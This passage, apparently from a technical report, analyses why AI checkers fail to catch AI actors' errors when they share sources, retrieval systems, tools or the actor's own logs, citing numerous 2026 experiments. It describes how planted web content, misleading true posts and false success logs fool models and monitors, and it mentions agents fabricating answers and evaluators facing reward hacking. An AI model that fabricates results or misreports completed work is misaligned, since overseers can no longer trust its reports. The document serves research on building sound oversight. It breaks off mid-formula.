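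Bara calls a report that adds no information an "epistemic Sybil", after Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network poses as many. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when one agent summarises a document, another translates the summary, and a third program counts the summary and the translation as two sources. Bara also uses a standard result in information theory to show that reports derived from one source cannot together contain more information about the question than the source does. A model can still add information from its training, for example by correcting a figure it was only supposed to paraphrase, and its training is then a further source of evidence.

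Numerical scores have the same weakness. Suppose three judges score a piece of work 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. The work might deserve about 8, or it might deserve 5 and all three judges might have overrated it by about 3. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that neither the scores nor the disagreement between them can distinguish these cases. Disagreement reveals only errors particular to one judge, so a company has to compare the scores with an outside measure of quality. That measure can also mislead, because its random errors look exactly like errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

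### Reading one source many times

It would also be a mistake to count every report from one source as a single observation. A model can misread a document, and a second reading may correct the mistake. Bara's shared-root model separates the error in the source from the errors in reading it. Let s² be the variance of the source's error and t² the variance of each reading error. If the reading errors are independent, then:

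error variance of the average of m readings = s² + t²/m

Repeated reading shrinks the second term but leaves s² unchanged. If each report comes from a separate source, the variance is (s² + t²)/m, and both kinds of error average out. The shared-root formula gives the same effective number when r equals s²/(s² + t²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the source.

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to one small Haiku-class model from Anthropic. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. True revenue averaged 500, and the memo's total typically differed from it by about 50, so even a model that calculated the total correctly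 would have been somewhat wrong.

Two methods then combined the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval. The naive method treated all reports as independent, while the other used the shared-root formula. A well-calibrated method's intervals should contain the true revenue about 95% of the time. The naive intervals did so 94.0% of the time with a single report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With those 32 reports, the typical error was about 5.5 times the method's estimate of it. The proportion of shared-root intervals that contained the true revenue stayed between 85% and 94%.

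Bara next kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. When all 16 came from one memo, the naive intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the shared-root method. When each report had its own memo, both methods reached 92.7%. This is strong evidence that the naive method failed because the reports shared a source, not because there were many of them.

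The shared-root intervals were still too narrow because the model tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Averaging 32 readings cut the typical error only from about 96 to 87, while the formula had predicted about 52. Bara estimated that the reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. With a correlation of c between reading errors, the formula becomes:

error variance of the average of m readings = s² + c·t² + (1 − c)t²/m

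This version brought the intervals back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test it only after the simpler formula had failed, but estimated its values from a separate set of memos.

The revised formula puts model-side correlation and operational coupling side by side. Similar models raise c, and a shared source leaves s² in place. The table uses Bara's estimates to calculate the typical error of the average report. (Errors in the main experiment were somewhat larger.)

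| Where the reports come from | One report | Two reports | Very many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same memo | 87 | 83 | 79 |
| Models with unrelated reading errors, same memo | 87 | 71 | 50 |
| A separate memo for each report | 87 | 62 | approaches 0 |

A company that adds a second vendor's model can move from the first row to the second only if the two models' reading errors are unrelated, and it needs new evidence to reach the third.

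The exact numbers apply to one small model and one artificial task. Many of the model's reading errors were arithmetic mistakes, which a stronger model would make less often. With fewer reading errors, a larger share of the remaining error would come from the memo, so rereading would help even less. Bara did not test how strongly reading errors correlate between different vendors' models.

### Whether the wording reveals the source

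One possible defence is to count reports that read alike as one. Bara tested a program that grouped reports with similar explanations. The program received four reports at a time, either all from one memo or from four separate memos. Bara also replaced the explanations with standard text written in one of two vocabularies, but kept the estimates the same.

Mixing the vocabularies raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Making the program more or less strict did not help, because at every setting it either merged at least 84.6% of the report pairs from different memos or split at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo.

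This test was deliberately harsh because the standard text contained nothing from the memos, so its wording could hardly have revealed which memo a report came from. The result shows that a change of wording can defeat such a program, but not how often that would happen with ordinary reports. Real explanations sometimes contain clues, such as an unusual error that two reports repeat.

A match that looks correct is much harder to interpret. In the backup example, the dashboard and the search API would have matched just as closely if two separate systems had each inspected a real backup.

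## Two models reading the same documents

A model that answers from documents reads only what a retrieval system puts into its context. If the actor's and checker's retrieval systems overlap at any step, both models may get the same wrong page or miss the page they need.

### Where two retrieval systems meet

Suppose a shop uses one vendor's model to answer customers' emails and another vendor's model to check the replies. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat. The shop's document store contains the current policy, which allows 14 days, and an old one that allowed 30.

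Retrieval begins with a decision about whether to search, and products handle this differently. In *Web search in Latin America* (2026), which compares language models with search engines, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar searched the web on every prompt, while Claude 3.5 Haiku decided for itself whether to search. The actor then turns the customer's question into one or more queries. An index, a searchable catalogue of the documents, returns candidate passages. Many indexes rely on an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Another model, a reranker, may then sort the candidates by relevance. Only the top few go into the actor's context.

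In the shop's document store, the old return policy is on a help page titled "How long do I have to return an item?", while the current policy is a clause in a long legal document. The actor's search ranks the help page first, and the clause is not among the top few results, so the actor tells the customer she has 30 days. The checker writes its own query, but it searches the same store with the same embedding model, finds the same help page and approves the reply.

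The correct answer was in the store, but neither model received it. A checker with a different embedding model or reranker might have found the clause, but it could not have done so if nobody had added the new policy to the store. On the open web, two assistants may share a search index because both vendors buy results from one search company. Neither assistant's search will then return a page missing from that index. Assistants with separate search systems can still read the same popular page, or copies of it on different sites.

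### Outdated, copied and planted pages

Somebody forgot to delete the shop's help page. Once they delete it, both models can give the right answer. A visible date might have warned a careful reader.

Copying is harder to notice because it makes one source look like several. Suppose a trade association gets a figure wrong in a press release. A news site rewrites the release, an encyclopedia article cites the news site, and a blog summarises the encyclopedia article. The actor reads the news story and the checker reads the blog. The two pages have different authors, dates and wording but agree on the figure, so the checker seems to have found independent confirmation. Search systems often make this worse by removing near-identical passages to save space, which leaves the copies that look least alike. Bara's theorem applies here too, so matching reports alone cannot always show whether they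 are independent.

Planted text is different because its author wants to mislead the reader. The author can put a recent date on the page, choose a title that matches the questions people ask, and publish many versions under different names. Checking the date or counting sources therefore offers little protection.

### Do competing assistants cite the same pages?

Competing assistants mostly cite different pages. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, compared the pages that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on one day in answer to 15 questions about one kind of business software. On average, two assistants shared 0.8% of the pages that either cited, and in 85% of the comparisons they shared none. Counting whole websites instead of exact addresses raised the average only to 2.7%.

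Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks such citations, and 15 questions on one subject are a small sample, but a larger audit had a similar result. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 26,266 different sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The four assistants' totals add up to 27,264, so at most 998 sources, or about 4%, appeared in more than one assistant's answers. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Baidu's and Google's Chinese-language results had only 103 of 3,183 websites in common. Even within Google, AI summaries and ordinary search results shared 18% of their sources on average, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026).

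Assistants' sources may overlap slightly more on narrow subjects. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked assistants to compare pairs of brands. The sources overlapped about one percentage point more for niche brands than for famous ones, because answers about niche brands drew on a smaller set of websites.

These figures come from finished products with their own search systems. A company that connects both models to one document store or search service should expect much more overlap. Tannenbaum found about 33% overlap between the same assistant's citations on consecutive days, roughly 42 times the overlap between different assistants.

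Low overlap is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because assistants do not cite everything they read and two different pages can repeat the same claim. Suppose somebody publishes a false claim on 150 websites, and each assistant has a 1% chance of reading each copy. If these chances are independent, an assistant reads at least one copy 78% of the time, and two assistants both do so 61% of the time. But they have a copy in common only about 1.5% of the time. An audit of their citations would find almost no overlap, even though both had usually read the false claim.

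Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that chatbots from different companies made similar mistakes despite their different sources. They gave six chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question came from a same-day BBC article in one of six languages. Grok 4 cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, perhaps because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. Claude still answered 90.4% of questions correctly, so it presumably found most of the facts on other pages. Some of those pages may have been rewrites of BBC stories.

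Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. One question was what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language maritime sources gave 10% to 12%, and chatbots answered from those instead. Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to a common weakness in how search systems handle Hindi. The test may exaggerate the similarity. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong options to be close to the right answer, so chatbots that missed the right article had the same few plausible wrong answers to choose from. The researchers also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

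Across all languages, 71.5% of the errors came from retrieval. The chatbot had either found nothing relevant or found a related page with different details. A checker that reread the actor's source could catch other mistakes, such as misreading it, attaching a fact to the wrong person or overriding it with a guess, but together these made up only about 19% of errors. (Three language models classified the errors, and they agreed unanimously on just over half.)

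### Planted claims repeated by several chatbots

The best-known test of planted web content concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots included products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to Shumlianskyi (2025), in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, the network had 150 websites and the audit tested 15 false claims.

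The 33% average does not measure how often the chatbots failed together. If all ten had repeated the same five claims, a second chatbot would have caught none of the first one's errors, whereas if each had repeated its own random five, the second would have caught about two-thirds of them.

A newer test had more encouraging results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia. On average, chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, but still challenged the claims more than half the time. One question was based on a false report that Ukraine, rather than Russia, had shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it,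 all of them rejected the premise.

The two tests used different claims, so they do not show how much chatbots improved between them. The subject also matters, because a chatbot can find many accurate pages about a widely reported event like the shelling but may find few that contradict a planted claim about something obscure.

Accounts of the 2025 audit differ on how the false claims reached the chatbots. Meduza's (2025) headline referred to training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages they find through live search. A checker with better sources can avoid a false claim that arrives through search, but if both models learned the claim in training, the error is a model-side correlation and may persist whatever they search.

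Repeating the questions with search turned off can show whether the chatbots relied on it. When Suzgun and colleagues did this with their English news questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, so the chatbots had clearly relied on search for those. Neither propaganda audit includes this comparison. The claims in the NPR test more likely reached the models through search, because they first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for most of the models' training data.

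The falsehood can also come from the question itself. A chatbot that explains why Ukraine bombed the monastery may have accepted what the user said without reading any planted page. When Suzgun and colleagues put a false detail in news questions, GPT-5 accepted it 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20% of the time. An actor and a checker that receive the same misleading question can therefore make the same error even if they search different sources.

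### A rumour assembled from true posts

Accurate documents can still lead to shared errors, because true statements can be misleading in combination. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, GPT-4.1-mini selected true material about the event, turned it into a series of short posts and arranged them so that a reader would infer the rumour. No post presented the rumour as fact.

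In one feed, a post placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack, and a later post reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which neither post established. In another feed, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports about hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

Fourteen models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families read the feeds as analysts. Each model first gave its interpretation of a feed without knowing the rumour, then judged whether the feed supported the rumour. It did this five times per rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku, so the choice of model made a large difference. But changing vendor was not enough to prevent the error, since feeds written by a GPT model also misled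 most of the models from other families.

Hu and colleagues then tried two ways of catching the errors. A majority vote of five analysts still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the original feed and the five analysts' reports, including their reasoning and confidence, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Access to the feed was not enough, because the judge could make the same unsupported inference from it.

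The five analysts appear to have been separate runs of one model, so the vote did not test a mixed panel. The judge comes closer to a check across vendors, because it was always the same DeepSeek model, even when the analysts were GPT or Claude models. However, it was a weak judge, because it accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it served as an analyst. The judge also read both the feed and the analysts' explanations, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, and stronger ones might do better.

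A possible defence is to check whether any single post would establish the claim if it were accurate. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that does this and warns the model when it finds no such post. With the monitor, four models made the right decision 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more often. Some of the gain may have come from a new option to answer "uncertain", which counted as correct when the claim was a rumour. The monitor also found no such post in 61% of the feeds built around true claims, so a gate that relied on it would delay a lot of correct work.

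### Errors that a model already finds plausible

An error in a shared document is more likely to mislead models that were already inclined to make it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models change their answers when a tool, document, user or other agent proposes one. They tested 12 models from four families in more than ten million trials, on subjects ranging from arithmetic to genetics. Before showing a model any evidence, they measured how likely it was to give each possible answer. A proposed answer was more persuasive if the model was already likely to give it.

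Their theory can be written in terms of odds:

final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × K

The odds compare the proposed answer with the correct one. K is how strongly the evidence pushes the model towards the proposed answer, and w is the weight the model gives to its initial view. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would have a w of 1. In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their initial views too little weight.

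Suppose w is 0.4, K is 4, and a document gives a wrong answer. If the model initially considered that answer a third as likely as the right one, the final odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and the model adopts it. If the model initially considered it 300 times less likely than the right one, the final odds are only about 0.4 to 1, and the model keeps the right answer. A document of this strength therefore changes the model's answer only if the model already found the error plausible.

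Reading the same documents connects model-side correlation with operational coupling. Kim and colleagues showed that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so a document containing that answer is likely to persuade both the actor and the checker. A document that is just as wrong but contains a less tempting error might persuade neither. Kawada and Kellis found that a source whose errors matched a model's typical mistakes lowered the model's accuracy more than a source that made random errors just as often. They tested models individually, so applying the result to pairs is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

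Models can adopt errors that they are able to recognise. On some logic problems, models correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it, but adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was given as evidence to use in their own answer. A gate should therefore require an explicit verdict from the checker on the actor's claim and act on that verdict, because a checker that redoes the task may adopt a claim it would reject if asked to check it.

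A company can use the same idea to decide which documents to verify first. It can ask both models its usual questions without giving them any documents, and note where both tend to give the same wrong answer. If a document in the shared store contains that answer, neither model is likely to flag the error.

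## Two models relying on the same tools and data

Tool results usually give a reader fewer clues to an error than documents do. A document has a title, a date and an argument that a reader can question, but a database query may return only a number or the word "complete". If the value is wrong but has the right format, nothing in the result reveals the error.

### How separate queries return the same fault

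Two models can call different tools that rely on the same underlying component. Suppose a hospital's actor model proposes cancelling a drug order because its stock lookup shows 400 doses left in the pharmacy. The checker model looks up the stock itself and also gets 400, but the pharmacy has only 40. Several faults could give both models the same wrong number.

Both tools may read the same cache, which stores recent answers to save time, or the same replica, a copy of a database that receives updates after a delay. If the cache or replica still holds last week's count, both tools return that count. Querying either tool again returns the same count until the system refreshes the data.

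The tools may also read two separate databases that are filled by the same extraction job, a program that copies records from a working system into other systems, often overnight. If last night's job skipped the doses that wards had taken, the pharmacy's dashboard and the purchasing department's database will both overstate the stock, even if they run on different machines.

Sometimes the data is correct but the connector, which turns a model's request into a query and returns the result, is faulty. If the connector drops an instruction to leave out expired stock, both models may count 360 expired doses as usable.

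A shared calculation service can also lead two models to the same wrong answer, even if they use separate databases. Each model might fetch the correct figure of 40 packs from its own database, then use the service to convert packs into doses. If the service assumes ten doses per pack when each pack contains one, both models get 400 doses instead of 40.

A list of tool names is not enough to show what two models share. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, covers the whole path from agent to tool, including the wrapper (the code that adapts a tool for agents) and the programming interface. A tool may work correctly while something else on the path loses part of its output. A bug in one tool can also affect others used for the same task, according to the audit.

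Some systems share data deliberately to save money. The checker in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) groups related requirements and reuses what it has already read, so one reading of a user's account data can inform two separate verdicts. An error in that reading can then make both verdicts wrong.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) separates three things that people may mean by an independent check: it does not copy the earlier result, it runs a new query, or it reads a different source. The checker at the hospital did the first two. Only a different source could have exposed the stale cache, but it would not have exposed the faulty calculation service.

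### Changing the model and the source separately

Zheng and colleagues compared the benefits of using a different model and using a different data source. They wrote 48 task templates, twelve each for job schedulers, data pipelines, storage systems and access management. Each template describes an operation and the conditions that make it safe. They created ten versions of each template and put every version in six situations, which gave 2,880 scenarios.

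One situation had no fault. In the others, the actor's view was stale, both the actor's and the checker's views were stale, an update was only partial, the outcome of a commit was ambiguous, or every source was degraded. Each faulty scenario contained a hidden change that was dangerous half the time and harmless otherwise, so a checker could not be right simply by rejecting everything.

As in the database example, the actor read A, A′ shared A's upstream data, and B was a separate copy with its own 10% chance of lagging behind.

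Two small models acted on the scenarios and produced 5,760 proposals. Zheng and colleagues then froze the proposals so that every combination of checkers judged the same ones. Each combination made two calls and approved a proposal only if both calls did. The first call always went to the model Qwen3-4B and used A′. The second went to either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini, a model from another family, and used either A′ or B.

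The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that each combination approved. It covers 849 unsafe proposals from 16 templates that the researchers had held out for testing.

| Second call | Reads A′ (shared data) | Reads B (separate copy) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing only the source lowered false approvals by 40.9 percentage points (95% interval 33.1 to 47.9). Changing only the model lowered them by 11.3 points (interval 3.8 to 21.5). The two effects were roughly additive, so a separate source reduced false approvals about as much with two models as with one.

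Asking the same model again with the same data barely helped. A single call to Qwen3-4B on A′ approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals, and a second call lowered this only to 74.2%. Phi-4-mini alone approved 63.6% on A′. The two models would have jointly approved about 48% if their errors had been independent, but they jointly approved 62.9%. Qwen3-4B therefore approved almost every unsafe proposal that Phi-4-mini approved.

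Some of this overlap could come from similarities between the two models. To test this, Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with rule-based programs whose own errors were independent by design. Two different programs approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, compared with 22.8% when one read the separate copy. This is strong evidence that shared data can cause most of the effect even when the models' own errors are uncorrelated.

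### When a separate source helps

The averages combine situations in which a separate source helps a great deal with others in which it helps very little.

| Situation | Same model, shared data | Different models, shared data | Same model, separate copy | Different models, separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actor's view is stale | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| A and A′ are both stale | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
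| Partial update | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous commit | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Every source is degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |

The second row is an experimental version of the backup example. Two different models that read the same stale data approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals. When one of them read the separate copy instead, the figure fell to 7.3%. In the first row, the fault in the actor's view did not affect A′, so even the same model caught most errors by looking again.

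A second copy of the data is useful only if the fault has not reached it too. When every source was degraded, moving the second call to B with the same model reduced false approvals only from 87.4% to 80.5%. Using a different model, Phi-4-mini, on B reduced them to 41.4%, but Phi-4-mini also rejected a lot of correct work.

### Better judgment or just more rejections

Even a checker that rejects proposals at random will approve fewer unsafe ones. Testing a checker's judgment therefore requires comparing how often it approves safe proposals with how often it approves unsafe ones. The table makes this comparison for single calls, using the error rates that Zheng and colleagues report.

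| Checker and source | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on A′ | 87.9% | 75.0% | 12.9 points |
| Phi-4-mini on A′ | 68.6% | 63.6% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B on B | 73.5% | 37.3% | 36.2 points |
| Phi-4-mini on B | 37.2% | 25.4% | 11.8 points |

Giving Qwen3-4B the separate copy made it reject more safe proposals, but it also became much better at telling safe proposals from unsafe ones. Phi-4-mini was worse at telling them apart than Qwen3-4B with either source. It approved fewer unsafe proposals mainly because it approved fewer proposals of any kind. Much of the 11.3-point benefit from changing the model may therefore come from strictness, while most of the benefit from changing the source seems to come from better recognition of unsafe proposals.

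Because of this strictness, using a different model for the second call prevented about five unsafe actions per 100 scenarios but lost about 18 safe completions. With one call on each source, using Qwen3-4B for both calls led to unsafe actions in 14.7% of scenarios and safe completions in 45.3%. Using Phi-4-mini for the second call reduced unsafe actions to 10.1% and safe completions to 27.5%.

Phi-4-mini was a poor checker for these tasks, and a strong second model from another vendor might do much better. Zheng and colleagues ran all the actors and checkers on a laptop, using small models with roughly 4 to 10 billion parameters. Larger models would probably misread fewer records, but they would still depend on those records being up to date.

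A separate source also helps only if the checker is competent enough to use it. Zheng and colleagues tested the same idea on 240 questions from FinQA, a benchmark about companies' financial tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of unsafe answers when given the corrupted shared table and 20% when given a correct separate one, so the better evidence did not help it. Even with the correct table, the actor got 43.3% of questions wrong, which suggests that these small models were too weak at the task for the source to matter.

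In another test with working software, agents changed a real database through a local service. When the shared cache was stale, two checkers that both read it let four unsafe changes through. When one of them read the database directly, none got through. Across all conditions, unsafe changes fell from 9.3% to 5.6% of episodes, but this difference was not statistically significant. Phi-4-mini rejected nearly every proposed change to the database's structure whatever it read, which hid much of the benefit. The average also includes cases where the data changed after both checks, and a different source cannot prevent those errors.

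Zheng and colleagues chose how often each fault occurred, so the 40.9-point effect does not estimate what a company would gain. A company whose shared data is rarely stale would gain less. The results support the narrower conclusion that, when shared data is the likely problem and the checker is competent, a separate source helps more than another model reading the same data.

### How often agents notice a wrong value

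Shared data would be less dangerous if models usually noticed wrong values. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the experiment with deliberately faulty tools in Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks involving file systems, travel bookings, share trading and similar systems. In most trials, one tool call failed partway through the task.

Three kinds of failure produced an error message: the tool timed out, was unavailable, or rejected a parameter as if somebody had renamed it. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the correct format, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low, or a list with an item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.2% to 91.6% of trials for each kind of error message, and in 58.8% of trials for wrong values.

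Even 58.8% overstates how well the agents did, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded and the result was correct. If they reported problems at that same rate when they hadn't noticed a wrong value, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values.

Some obvious remedies did not work. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, had a detection rate across all kinds of failure 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families. That comparison covers only three pairs of models, and the difference was clearest for Qwen. A language model judged whether each agent had noticed a failure from what the agent wrote, so it could not count agents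 that noticed a problem but didn't mention it. It agreed with a human coder in 86% of the trials that both assessed.

Kraishan tested agents one at a time, so the results do not show how often an actor and a checker would miss the same wrong value. If each misses 41% of wrong values, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 17%, if their misses are independent, to 41%, if they miss the same values. Correlation between the models themselves would push the figure towards 41%.

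Stale data is probably harder to notice than the errors in this experiment. A fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity is visibly wrong, but an out-of-date backup record looks exactly like a current one. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on real e-commerce workflows, left stale values out of its tests because an agent needs an earlier value or a date to recognise a stale record, and the agents tested had neither.

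The errors they did include were still difficult. In one example, a user mainly watches videos about local football, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the profile tool labels the user's interest "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The label is a valid category, so the agent gets no error message and may recommend the wrong products.

Zhang and colleagues placed ten recent models at the same point in a task and gave them a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an open failure. Wrong values cut the task success rate roughly in half, and models consistently had more trouble with them than with open failures. Many models did not notice the error. Some noticed it but did not fetch the value again, and others fetched the right value but did not use it in the final answer. A simple component that checked the agent's current information made models notice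 the error and refetch the value more often, but it improved the final results only slightly.

Having a second model watch the tool results can help more. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents used eight working tools with nine types of fault. In 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, the agent confidently gave a made-up answer. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data the first time it saw it, before any retry. Fabrication was less common when a monitoring model compared the agent's work with the tool outputs and told the agent what to correct. However, such a monitor can catch only errors that show up in those outputs.

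### When asking again helps

Repeating a request works well against a fault that occurs once but poorly against one that persists. Tao and Yin tested both kinds of fault with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in which a program between the agent and its tools changes some of the results. The tools run normally, and the source tables stay correct. In one task, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent receives a result that gives this figure for Store A.

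Checking whether the number is reasonable cannot catch this error, because $450,000 is the correct amount for a different store. The agent has to look at the original rows. Other tasks contain wrong totals, reversed treatment and control groups, or outdated column descriptions.

Tao and Yin tested a GPT model in three agent frameworks. The agents completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks correctly when the results they received were accurate, but success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when Tao and Yin corrupted those results. On a smaller set of numerical tasks, average success fell from 99% to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 99% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Model choice can therefore change how often bad data causes a wrong answer, at least when the agent can still find the correct data.

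Tao and Yin then tried four ways of working with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the program corrupted only the first suitable result, a single attempt got 89% of tasks right. Starting over and using the second answer got 100% right. Giving the second attempt the first answer and asking it to check the source data got 90%, and adding a detailed checklist raised this to 97%.

The plain retry did well because the fault had gone by the second attempt, so the same question returned the right answer whether or not the agent suspected a problem. The apparent weakness of explicit checking may come from the automatic scoring. On 20 tasks that people also marked, explicit checking scored 80% with the scoring program and 100% with the human markers, the same as the plain retry.

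In a more controlled experiment, Tao and Yin tested what happens when the fault persists, using 24 questions about real data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Claude Haiku 4.5 first received a corrupted result and got every question wrong. It then either started again or reviewed its earlier work, twice for each question, with a new result from the same query.

| Result of the new query | Correct after starting again | Correct after reviewing |
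|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Corrupted again | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The agent could have found the error even in the second row, because the tool still answered other queries correctly. For example, if the tool returned a wrong average, the agent could have asked for the total and the count and divided one by the other. It never tried this kind of check when the new result was also corrupted. When the new result was accurate and contradicted the earlier one, the agent ran other queries in 10 of 48 reviews. This suggests that a model is more likely to investigate further when results conflict than when they match. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model and few cases, and a stronger model might think of the second calculation.

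A larger test corrupted suitable results with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent ran a fresh check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. Each of the other 23 runs included at least one accurate result, but Tao and Yin's program could find the correct answer in only one of them, so most of the accurate results may not have contained what the agent needed.

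These tests used small, mostly invented tables, and the second attempt always used the same model as the first, so they do not show how a checker from another vendor would have responded to a repeated error. They were also easier than the backup example because the source tables were always correct. None of the 133 original tasks offered a different source to check against, but an agent could find the right answer by rereading the tables, provided the tool returned them unaltered. If the tables had been wrong, as the backup inventory was, rereading them would have confirmed the error.

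## Checkers that read the other model's logs, summaries and verdicts

A fault in a shared document or database reaches the actor and the checker separately. But when the checker reads the actor's logs, summaries or conclusions, the actor can pass its own error directly to the checker. This can happen even when the original data is correct, if the checker doesn't read that data or gives more weight to the actor's account.

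Suppose an insurer asks an agent to send renewal letters to 5,000 customers. The agent hands the batch to a mailing service, which rejects 200 letters because the addresses are incomplete. The trace contains a success message that means only that the service received the batch, but a checker may take it as proof that every letter went out. The agent may also have received a warning about the rejected letters and left it out of the summary that the checker reads.

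Other models can repeat the error. A weaker first checker may mark the job as passed, and a stronger checker may accept that verdict instead of counting the letters. The system may then save the job in a shared memory as an example of a successful mailing, and another model may copy the procedure next year. The specification may also be at fault. If it defines the job as complete once every customer with a valid address has a letter, the checker will correctly confirm that the actor met the definition, even though 200 customers got no letter.

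### Success messages and unfinished actions

Some video-generation systems use a language model to plan a scene, send the plan to a video model, and ask a checker whether the clip shows what the user requested. The checker often also receives the execution log, which can help explain where a long job went wrong. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, tested whether the log changes the checker's verdict on what is visible in the clip.

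Xu generated clips from prompts with two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. The second event happened in 50 of the clips and did not happen in 59. In a typical failure, the woman holds the mug but never drinks. Each checker looked at 16 frames from a clip and decided whether the second event had happened. Xu kept the frames the same and changed only the accompanying text.

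The table gives the share of failed clips that each checker accepted. The first three are open-weight models.

| Checker | Frames only | With a log reporting success | With the log and an instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

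Logs could also make the open-weight models reject good clips. When the log described a different action, the 32B model's acceptance of correct clips fell from 82% to zero, though the model was fairly resistant to false narration and subtitles.

The log in this test falsely stated that an automatic check had found every event in the clip, which a checker could reasonably have treated as a second opinion. Xu also tested 36 of the failed clips with a plainer log that contained only the request, the plan and a success status. The 8B model still accepted 72% of these clips. The 32B model accepted 25%, and was misled much more easily when the log claimed that something had checked the clip.

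Xu expects text to matter most when the frames leave the checker unsure. The theory can be written as:

chance of acceptance = σ(v + t)

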